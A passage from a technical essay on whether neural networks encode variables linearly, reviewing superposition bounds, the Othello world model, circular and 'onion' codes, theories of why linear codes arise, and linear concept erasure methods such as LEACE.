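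The k² comes from requiring that a probe never fail on any combination of k features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that on the order of k log m dimensions are enough to make an error unlikely for one given set of active features with random directions. For ten active features out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 1,530 dimensions without noise, compared with 22,000 for the worst-case guarantee.

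Linear decoding may work even better on real text. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and if their directions are similar, each strengthens the readout of the other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) analyses this constructive interference between correlated features. Nonlinear decoding would mostly help with unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", so a language model has less to gain from it than the table suggests.

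A network could use even fewer dimensions by *encoding* nonlinearly, for instance by storing the indices of the active features. But Vompa points out that a small error in an index turns one feature into another, whereas a small error in a sum of directions shifts the readings slightly. Such a code would also be hard to learn by gradient descent.

### Recovering features step by step

Suppose a network did store features too densely for linear reading. The search for the feature values with the smallest total size can be run, in a slightly relaxed version, by iterative soft-thresholding. If the features are never negative, it starts from the estimate ẑ = 0 and repeats the step

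ẑ ← ReLU(ẑ + η Aᵀ(x − Aẑ) − θ)

Here x is the activation, the columns of A are the feature directions, and x − Aẑ is the part of x that the current estimate ẑ doesn't explain. Multiplying this remainder by Aᵀ measures how much of each feature's direction is left in it. The method scales the result by a step size η and adds it to ẑ, then subtracts a threshold θ and sets negative values to zero. This removes small values, which are mostly interference.

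The first step from zero gives ẑ = ReLU(ηAᵀx − θ), which is the hidden layer of an MLP with input weights ηAᵀ and biases −θ. If the output weights are −A, the layer adds −Aẑ to the stream, leaving x − Aẑ.

Later steps fit a transformer less well because they also need ẑ. It has m entries, but the stream is assumed to have fewer than m dimensions. The network could store ẑ in superposition in another subspace, but reading it linearly would reintroduce the interference.

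The method also needs one neuron per feature at each step, or two if features can be negative. For a million features, this is over 300 times the width of GPT-2 small's MLP layer. So a transformer can't decode all its features this way, though it might decode a few hundred that share a small subspace.

Decoding can also take more steps than a model has layers. Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only the last is active. With η = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, the first step gives the estimate (0.25, 0.25, 0.40). The estimates for the two inactive features don't reach zero until step 19, but GPT-2 small has only 12 MLP layers. Raising θ to 0.3 brings them to zero by step 3, but the estimate for the active feature then settles at 0.4 instead of 1.

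A variant called LISTA fixes the number of steps in advance and learns the matrices and thresholds. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can implement this type of decoding. Like the universality proofs for attention, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

### Computing with features in superposition

A layer needs one neuron per feature only if it unpacks every feature. Research on computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more features than it has neurons, shows how a network can avoid this requirement.

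*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute the "and" of every pair of on-or-off features, when only a few features are on at once. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. To tell whether features 1 and 2 are both on, a later readout averages all the neurons that read both. Other features that are on rarely activate many of these neurons, so the average is nearly correct.

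The small errors that remain could grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correction layers, which read superposed features and write them back with less interference. A network of width d can then emulate a logical circuit of width roughly d^1.5. This is a form of decoding spread over layers, since each correction layer reduces interference just enough for the next computation.

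Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, do better by removing the error completely at each stage. Their construction defines one matrix that expands the n-dimensional activation into an approximate value for every feature, and another that compresses those values back to n dimensions. The network uses only the product of the two, an n × n matrix, so it never produces the expanded vector. Constants and ReLUs then remove the noise from the compressed vector. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference in capacity to this thresholding after each stage.

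About √m′ log m′ neurons are enough to compute m′ pairwise "ands". If the network uses square matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons are necessary, whatever the activation function. Such a network with n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, which is 89,000 for n = 768 with constants omitted.

Whether a network needs nonlinear codes at all may depend on how many features are active at once. Adler and Shavit mainly analyse the case where only two inputs are on at once. Linear storage then has room for far more features than a layer could compute, so a denser code would have no benefit. This is much less clear with ten or more active features, because the space needed for linear storage rises steeply. However, the resources needed for their construction also grow exponentially with the number of active features.

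Both constructions keep features linearly readable between layers, and Hänni and colleagues give a reason for wanting this. They prove that if a flat boundary separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it by only a tiny gap, the "and" of two such features may not be separable even after an MLP layer. If linear probes recover both features with a small error, two neurons can read them off, and the "and" is then easy to compute. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for the defender, because it concerns variables that later layers combine with others. But it is only a claim about what is convenient, and the paper allows that a full account of real networks might include some nonlinear features.

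The same paper weakens the inference that a model uses whatever can be read linearly from its activations. An MLP layer with random weights and enough neurons makes the "and" of every pair of its inputs linearly readable. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why probes find exclusive-ors that language models have no apparent use for.

There is still little evidence that training produces such computation. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a layer of 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. When the loss was the mean fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors heavily, the network gave each input its own sparse pattern of neurons and appeared to compute all 100 functions.

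Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of error correction in six language models. Layers that correct errors should suppress noise in arbitrary directions more than changes along a feature's direction. They rotated the activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far they had to rotate it before the activation near the end of the network changed by a set amount. The candidate feature directions were differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

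If a model responded only to the overall size of a change, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need the same angle as either one alone. A fitted exponent p measures the departure from this, with p = 2 meaning no departure. Random directions gave about 2, and the candidate features gave about 2.3 across the models. The difference is consistent but small, since p = 2.3 works out to an equal mixture having to go only about 5% further than a pure feature direction. The method tests only directions, so it can't detect a nonlinear code.

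### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Decoding in one layer and using the result in another requires later layers to build on what earlier ones wrote. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this dependence in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's output changed relative to its usual size.

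Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often changed later layers' outputs a lot, whereas skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though layers in both halves mattered about as much for the final prediction. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few at the very top. When they applied the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer, the predictions began to converge on the final one around the middle of the network. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

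This suggests that chains of decoding and use are mostly in the first half of the network. The output of late layers is mainly for the unembedding, which reads linearly. So the readout argument supports linear maps better for late-layer outputs than for variables in the early and middle layers, which many later nonlinear components can still read.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems use more of the network. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts that had to be combined to answer a question. When they trained linear maps from each layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to each layer of a 14-billion-parameter one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more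 layers. If so, a variable may become linearly readable gradually, with no single layer at which a linear alignment starts to work.

The experiments used few examples and measured how much a layer's output changed, not which variable changed. A small change could still carry the variable that decides the answer. Shallow composition is also not inevitable, since transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths problems used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation.

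Language models can also compose results by writing intermediate steps as text. When a model writes an intermediate result as a token, the result passes through the unembedding, so it must be linearly readable from the last normalised activation at that position, however earlier layers encoded it.

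## How variables that trained networks use are encoded

The capacity bounds and hand-built decoders show what a network could do with a nonlinear code. To learn which codes training produces, researchers have to find a variable in a trained network, change it and check that the output changes to match. The best-known code that they identified as nonlinear in this way was later found to be linear.

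### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an 8-layer GPT to continue lists of moves, given only as names of squares. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Leaving every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data raised the error only to 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

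They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, but probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. To check that the network used this information, they adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified a disc as the other colour. The network's predicted moves then mostly matched the altered board. By these tests, the network encoded the colour of each disc nonlinearly and used it.

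Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the variable. Their probes had to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes reached 99.6% on this task, compared with 75.0% for colour. They could also edit the board by adding a fixed vector at each layer. On 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board:

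| Edit | Errors with no edit | Nonlinear edit (Li and colleagues) | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two sets of results are consistent because a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of its ownership and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and white otherwise. A network that stores ownership and turn along separate directions therefore determines the colour without making it linearly accessible. This also explains the 75% accuracy, since about half the squares are empty over a typical game, and a probe that detects empty squares perfectly and guesses the colour of the rest is right about three quarters of the time.

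*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies and attributes the encoding to the rules for legal moves, which depend only on which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent. With this encoding, the same neurons can check for legal moves on both players' turns.

Suppose a researcher ran DAS on this network with "the disc is black" as the variable. Swapping the ownership direction would give the right colour when the base and the source have the same player to move, and the wrong colour otherwise. A nonlinear map could combine ownership with the turn and get every case right. The researcher might then conclude that the network encodes colour nonlinearly, even though a linear map would have worked with ownership as the variable. Li and colleagues' nonlinear edit was also nearly as effective as the linear one, so a successful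 nonlinear edit is weak evidence that the code is nonlinear.

Some details fit the earlier account of attention as linear copying. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its name has appeared in the list of moves, and a linear probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before the first attention layer and 98.9% accurate just after it. But Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes recovered the whole board. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to have both a board representation and some shortcuts that don't need the full board.

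### Days, months and numbers

Other variables have curved codes that fit in a small linear subspace. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the main examples. Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition on a helix, which is a circle stretched along a straight axis. The character counts discussed earlier follow a similar curve.

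Suppose a network places the twelve months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with December at 0 degrees and March at 90. Linear probes can recover the cosine and sine of the angle exactly, but the best linear estimate of the month's number from these two coordinates explains only about 63% of its variance. If the base is March, at (0, 1), and the source is December, at (1, 0), swapping only the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which lies off the circle in the direction halfway between January and February. Swapping both coordinates gives December.

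Two dimensions are enough for a linear map, as with the angles in the attention section. Whether circles count against the linear representation hypothesis depends on its definition. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that required each feature to be one-dimensional, which circles violate, and a later version that emphasizes linearity and allows features with several dimensions.

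A network that encodes months on a circle could find the month six months after August by starting at August, at 240 degrees, and rotating by 180 degrees to reach February, at 60. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays and hours. On questions that add at most one full cycle, the model got 82%, 92% and 97% right, respectively.

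They used DAS to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. These had at most 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours. Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping either input worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the IIA fell by about 80 percentage points for the starting month and reached 100% for the answer. So the model combines the inputs in that MLP, at the final token. But when they repeated the search for circles at that token, they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25.

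What the model stores after layer 18 is 14, the ordinary sum of 6 and 8. Feucht and colleagues showed this by swapping activations between tasks:

- Moving the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across the three calendar and clock tasks, such swaps worked at least 40% of the time.
- Moving the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or oddly 114. This worked in over 60% of cases and never produced the name of a month.
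- Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but produced different numbers when moved into addition.
- For questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", this swap still recovered the correct sum (30) 63% of the time.

This shows that a perfect IIA doesn't establish which variable a subspace holds. Within the months task, a subspace that holds "February" and one that holds "14" pass the same test, because the later layers turn both into February. The linear map found the right place, but only the swap between tasks showed that it held the sum.

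Llama represents this sum with circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, rather than 12. Linear probes trained on addition recover the sine and cosine of the sum's position in each cycle. The position in the cycle of 10, for example, gives the last digit. The sine and cosine of a sum are combinations of products of the sines and cosines of its parts, and gated MLP layers such as Llama's can compute products. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, which fall into groups for different cycle lengths.

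They also steered the model by rotating each of these points to the angle for a new sum, which shifted the answers accordingly. The edit sets the angle and the length separately, so it is nonlinear even though it stays within a linear subspace. They had to multiply the length by 10, which suggests that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

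Csordás and colleagues found a code in which no linear subspace isolates the variable. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector, the state, as their memory. Each network had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The networks' states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions, and every network repeated 95% to 100% of sequences without error.

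They first hypothesized that the state stores each position's token in its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to give each position. The hypothesis held for the largest networks and failed completely for the smallest. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which explained the mid-sized networks but not the smallest.

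The clue was in the update gates, the numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each new token enters the state. In the large networks, different gates shut sharply at different times, which reserves some dimensions for each position. In the small ones, all the gates closed gradually together, so position seemed to determine the scale at which each token was stored. To test this, they learned an embedding for each token and a scaling rule for each position. They then replaced a token by subtracting its scaled embedding from the state and adding the new one at the same scale. The share of edits after which the network repeated the intended sequence was:

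| Dimensions of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled embeddings | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

For example, suppose token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has the direction (0, 1), and the three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives the state (1.01, 0.1). The first coordinate is larger, so the network outputs A. Subtracting A at scale 1 leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next output is B. Subtracting B at scale 0.1 leaves (0.01, 0), so the last output is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation" because each output peels off a layer.

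The third token can't be read linearly. Its contribution lies along the same directions as the first token's and is a hundred times smaller, so for random sequences the best linear estimate explains about 0.01% of its variance. The state is still a sum of fixed vectors, one for each token at each position, so the code is linearly represented but not linearly accessible in the sense of Garg and colleagues. A researcher can replace the third token by subtracting its vector and adding another, but first has to identify the current token, which takes a nonlinear procedure that a linear alignment map can't supply.

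There is good evidence that the small networks use this code. The accuracy of the edits fell to 21% when the scaling parameters were fixed so that they could not vary with position. In the 64-dimensional networks, linear probes, MLP probes and a recurrent probe that did not see its own earlier outputs all failed to decode the sequence, but a probe designed to remove tokens one at a time decoded it with 98% accuracy. DAS worked on equally small networks trained without feeding each output back in as the next input, so network size alone does not explain its failure on the others.

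The scaled-embedding edit's accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network lacks linear subspaces, because the edit also works on large networks that have them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because the scaling rule can imitate those networks' gates closely enough.

These networks are also some evidence against the readout argument. A GRU's gates and output layer apply matrices to its state, though the gates also multiply the state entry by entry. Yet the small networks learned to use tokens that no matrix can extract from the state. They decode these tokens over several time steps, as a transformer might over several layers.

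The code works only for tasks that need the tokens in a fixed order, because the tokens stored at larger scales have to be removed first. Giving each pair of token and position its own direction would take about 300 directions in 64 dimensions, whereas 30 directions at different scales are enough. Large networks had room for the linear solution and learned it. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suggest that language models may face similar pressure because they fit many features into a relatively small residual stream.

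### The search in language models

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists concentric codes of this kind only for GRUs. This is limited evidence about transformers, because the survey covers only papers framed as work on the linear representation hypothesis. The transformer examples in its list of nonlinear codes are mostly circles and spirals, which a linear map with enough dimensions can still swap. The length of the count vector in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may encode the model's confidence, is only a partial parallel, because it encodes one quantity and not a whole sequence.

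Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, searched for a nonlinear variable more directly. Kim used an invertible neural network as the alignment map and trained it by swapping one of its output coordinates between runs. The only test was changing whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decline requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nonlinear map scored 0.81 and 0.76 on the two models, while a linear map trained the same way scored 0.01 and 0.07.

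The large gap has at least three possible explanations. Kim's is that the models encode this variable nonlinearly in their middle layers. The variable may instead occupy several linear dimensions, which a linear map restricted to one coordinate would miss, as with the months. Or the nonlinear map may have found an edit that works without matching any variable the model normally uses.

Kim argues against the last of these by showing that the same procedure is largely ineffective in early layers and weaker in late ones, so it can't fit a useful map just anywhere. This is somewhat reassuring, but a flexible map could fail in early layers simply because the information is not there yet. Established linear methods, which edit the activations at hundreds or thousands of places, scored about as well as the nonlinear map. The nonlinear edit used a single place and made far smaller changes, but linear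 edits can clearly control the behaviour too.

A fairer linear comparison would let the map swap two, four or eight dimensions at the same place. If the linear map still failed where the nonlinear map worked, that would strengthen the case for a nonlinear code. Swapping the coordinate in inputs unlike the training data, and checking that other behaviour stays the same, would expose an edit that only happens to produce the desired output. The Othello case also suggests looking for a better definition of the variable.

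### Why linear codes are common

Most of the variables researchers have found are encoded linearly, in one or several dimensions. According to the readout explanation, networks learn linear codes because the next layer can use them with little computation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) quotes a similar speculation by Nanda and colleagues, that "matrix multiplication can easily extract a different subset of linear features for each neuron". This explanation is weaker than the claim that networks can use only linear codes, and nothing in the previous sections is evidence against it.

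The main rival explanation attributes linearity to the training objective. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from a simplified language model with a vector f(x) for each text x and a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y after x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

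log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king))

Suppose that in texts that don't reveal anyone's gender, "queen" is as likely relative to "king" as "woman" is relative to "man". If the model has learned these ratios, g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) have the same dot product with f(x) for every such text x. The two differences therefore have the same projection onto the subspace that these vectors f(x) span, so gender has a consistent direction there.

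The assumption about ratios is strict, because in real text gender depends on many other things. Jiang and colleagues' second argument avoids it by looking at texts that settle the gender, where the wrong token should have a probability of zero. The model can approach zero only by making the dot product ever larger, so learning each difference vector becomes the same problem of separating "male" texts from "female" ones. Earlier work shows that gradient descent on this kind of loss converges to the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. All the difference vectors therefore end up pointing the same way.

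The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem and first holds the text vectors fixed. For the case where f and g train together, the proof assumes that they start out orthogonal and equally long. In simulations with three to seven yes-or-no concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was 0.97 or higher. The differences still aligned when Jiang and colleagues left out some combinations of concepts. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of a passage aligned best with differences between related pairs of tokens, though less closely than in the simulations.

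Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. This holds for how the model computes f(x), about which they assume nothing, but they do assume that the model scores tokens with a dot product, which is a linear readout. Their result therefore explains how training with a linear readout produces consistent directions at the last layer. Both their result and the readout explanation would be needed there.

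*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* addresses why some variables become linearly readable and others don't, a question both leave open. It argues that when a model has to pass information through a small number of dimensions, next-token training preserves the directions that are common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, a direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. The directions this theory picks out were the most linearly readable in synthetic settings, trained transformers and pretrained language models.

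### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The two explanations are hard to tell apart by observing a trained model, since it has both linear readers and a next-token objective. Watching a model train may not separate them either. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) tracks twelve linguistic variables, such as part of speech, through the training of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint, it measures how much of the loss gradient falls within the subspace a linear probe uses. For example, if a subspace with 1% of the dimensions holds 4% of the squared gradient, it holds four times as much as it would if the gradient were spread evenly. The paper corrects this measure for the result a probe trained on random labels would give.

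The gradient's first peak in a variable's subspace came before the steepest improvement in the probe in 11 of 12 cases for the smaller model and 9 of 12 for the larger. This fits the idea that the loss drives the formation of linear codes. But the gradient reaches a middle layer through the matrices of all the later layers, so the readout explanation predicts the same pattern. The method also starts from linear probes, so it provides no evidence about variables with nonlinear codes.

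Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. In a modular division experiment by Saurez and colleagues, a transformer with an MLP output layer sometimes learned a code that a linear probe could not read. So next-token-style training alone does not guarantee a linear code, but this does not refute the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, which assume a linear output layer.

The small GRUs provide a second test of the readout explanation. When the network received its previous output as input, it could remove one token at a time, and it learned to store tokens by magnitude. Without that input, networks of the same size stored tokens in linear subspaces. The code therefore seems to depend on what the decoder can do, which supports a broad form of the explanation. The results don't support the narrower claim that readers that begin with a matrix need linear codes, because both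 kinds of GRU have such readers.

Differences between variables within one model suggest that the explanation lies in the training data instead. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map could recover a country's capital from the model's activation for the country, but not a company's chief executive from the activation for the company. Relations tended to be linear when the paired terms often occurred together in the training text. The same matrices read both kinds of relation, so the architecture can't explain the difference, but a rule based on frequency and usefulness might. The link with frequency is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether it is causal.

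Both explanations have the most trouble with the middle layers. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Jiang and others cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find linear codes most clearly in the middle. For example, linear probes and edits for sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness work best there. Under the simplest readout explanation, linear codes should instead be clearest at the last layer, because only the unembedding reads without a nonlinear step afterwards. The codes may be clearer in the middle partly because the last layers prepare the next token and may discard variables like sentiment.

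One way to test this is to train transformers that differ only in the MLP layers that read the middle of the residual stream. If the readout explanation is right, networks with gated layers, whose neurons can each read an exclusive-or, should leave more variables encoded as exclusive-ors for the next layer to decode. If the objective and the data determine the encoding, both networks should encode the same variables linearly. The reverse experiment would keep the layers the same and change the loss, for example by training the network to predict numbers instead of tokens.

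## Erasing linearly readable information to see whether the network still uses the variable

Researchers can test step 3 of the readout argument without training new networks. If a later layer can use a variable only when it is linearly accessible, then deleting everything a linear probe could learn about the variable should stop it from affecting the output. The test is whether the variable still affects the output after the deletion. A drop in performance shows only that the network was using linearly readable information, which nobody disputes.

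### Equal class means

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) gives an exact criterion for when a variable has been linearly erased. Suppose each activation belongs to one class of a variable such as part of speech. The activations linearly guard the variable if no linear predictor, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy and squared error.

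They prove that activations linearly guard a variable exactly when all its classes have the same mean activation. Suppose the means are equal, and take any linear predictor:

1. Replace each prediction with the average prediction for its class. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the average loss.
2. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's mean activation.
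3. The means are all the same, so the predictor now gives one answer for every input. The original predictor therefore did no better than a constant guess.

Conversely, if one class's mean differs from the overall mean, a small change to the weights of the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy.

The guarantee covers the average loss, not the share of correct answers. Suppose class A is always at 0 on a line, while class B is at −1 two thirds of the time and at 2 otherwise. Both means are 0, so the criterion holds. But if the classes are equally common, the rule "B if below −0.5" is right 83% of the time, and a single neuron can apply it.

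### The LEACE projection

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For a variable z with two classes, the formula is

r(x) = x − d [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector d lists the covariance of each coordinate with z, so it is parallel to the line between the two class means. The fraction is the output of a linear probe for z, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of d. This is equivalent to rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, projecting out the direction that correlates with z, and undoing the rescaling. With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions.

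For the "cat" and "happy" features, suppose half of all texts are about cats and, independently, half are happy. For the activation (c + h, h), d points along cat's own direction (1, 0), and the probe is (1, −1). LEACE returns (h + 0.5, h), which removes the cat value and keeps the happy value intact. An orthogonal projection that sets the first coordinate to its mean also makes the class means equal, but it changes the activations by twice as much in average squared distance.

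### Erasing an exclusive-or

Now let the activation be two bits (p, q), with all four combinations equally common. The two activations where the bits agree have the same sum as the two where they differ, so both classes have mean (0.5, 0.5). The activations therefore already linearly guard the exclusive-or, so LEACE leaves them unchanged, and the two-neuron MLP from earlier reads it as well as before. The length code gives the same result, because the vectors of each length average to zero.

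A defender of step 3 can correctly reply that the MLP uses p and q, which are linearly accessible, and that erasing both would also remove the exclusive-or. But this means the result of an erasure test depends on which variable the researcher erases.

### What survives in real activations

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether information survives linear erasure in GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They used words labelled as male-biased or female-biased, and a linear classifier initially predicted the label with over 99% accuracy. After they removed one direction, chosen to defeat linear classifiers, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 97%.

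They also tried to erase nonlinear information with kernels. A kernel is a similarity score that equals a dot product after mapping the vectors into a larger space. For a quadratic kernel, that space includes products of coordinates, so a linear function can compute an exclusive-or there. They removed a direction in the larger space and trained a network to find vectors in the original space that match the result. With polynomial kernels, this cut the accuracy of a classifier using the same kernel to 59% on average. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still got 98%, and the MLP got 97% whichever kernel they used for the erasure.

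These results show that the information is present, but not that a network would use it, because GloVe vectors don't pass through later layers. A sharper test would compare LEACE with an eraser that removes all information about a variable. If the complete eraser changed a network's output more than LEACE did, the difference would measure how much the network relied on nonlinear information, provided both erasers left all other information intact.

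No such eraser is available yet. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that in vision models trained on bird photographs, LEACE can leave information in the covariances of the activations, which a quadratic classifier recovers. Equalising the classes' covariances as well as their means would remove the exclusive-or, but *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that all its quadratic methods backfired, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brings some probes down to near-random accuracy, and erases more as it keeps fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures the trade-off between erasing a variable and keeping the activations useful. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*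 (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that the general problem is intractable, because an activation could in principle hold a variable in encrypted form.

### Leaks through a softmax

Choosing a token means comparing the linear scores from the unembedding, and that comparison is not a linear operation. Step 3 therefore has a problem even at the unembedding, where it looked safest because no nonlinear layer follows.

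Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, study erasure using log-linear models, which are linear layers followed by a softmax. A variable is log-linearly guarded if no such model predicts it better than a constant guess. They ask whether a log-linear model trained on the erased activations for another task can reveal the variable through its predictions.

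For a two-valued variable and a second model that chooses between two classes, they prove that the variable can't be recovered from the model's choice. The model chooses by applying a threshold to a linear score, so guessing the variable from that choice also amounts to thresholding a linear score, which guardedness rules out. The proof assumes that the guard covers classifiers that output only two probability values, which amounts to covering thresholds. Equal class means don't guarantee that thresholds are covered, as the example of classes A and B shows.

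With more classes the protection can fail. Suppose the activations form four clusters at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the variable is 1 in the first and third clusters and 0 in the others. This is the exclusive-or code again, with bits written as 1 and −1. Give a four-class model the scores

x + y, −x + y, −x − y, x − y

At (1, 1) the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the first class scores highest. A different class scores highest in each cluster, so the variable can be read from the top-scoring class. Yet each individual score has the same average for both values of the variable.

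They tested this on BERT's vectors for short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After erasure, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the majority. Classifiers trained to choose between two professions revealed little about gender. But when classifiers were deliberately trained to leak gender, four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost perfectly. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to do this, so they need not leak that much. Still, GPT-2's unembedding has 50,257 classes, so a variable that no linear probe can detect may affect which token the model predicts. If a variable counts as used when it changes the predicted token, Step 3 can fail even at the last reader.

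### Erasure inside language models

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method of erasing a property from a language model's activations and measuring how its word predictions change. They tested it on BERT, using an earlier erasure method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

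Some properties that probes could read did not matter for word prediction. A probe for whether a word starts a phrase was 85% accurate, against 59% for guessing, but erasing the property slightly improved word prediction. Erasing parts of speech or dependency labels (a word's grammatical role, such as subject) greatly damaged it. However, to erase dependency labels, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations.

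Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with more precise erasers in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table gives word prediction accuracy in percent after erasure at the last layer, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy without erasure is 94.1%.

| Erased property | INLP, Elazar and colleagues | INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | LEACE, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
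|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 7.1 (12.3) | 8.7 (4.7) | 86.8 (93.7) |
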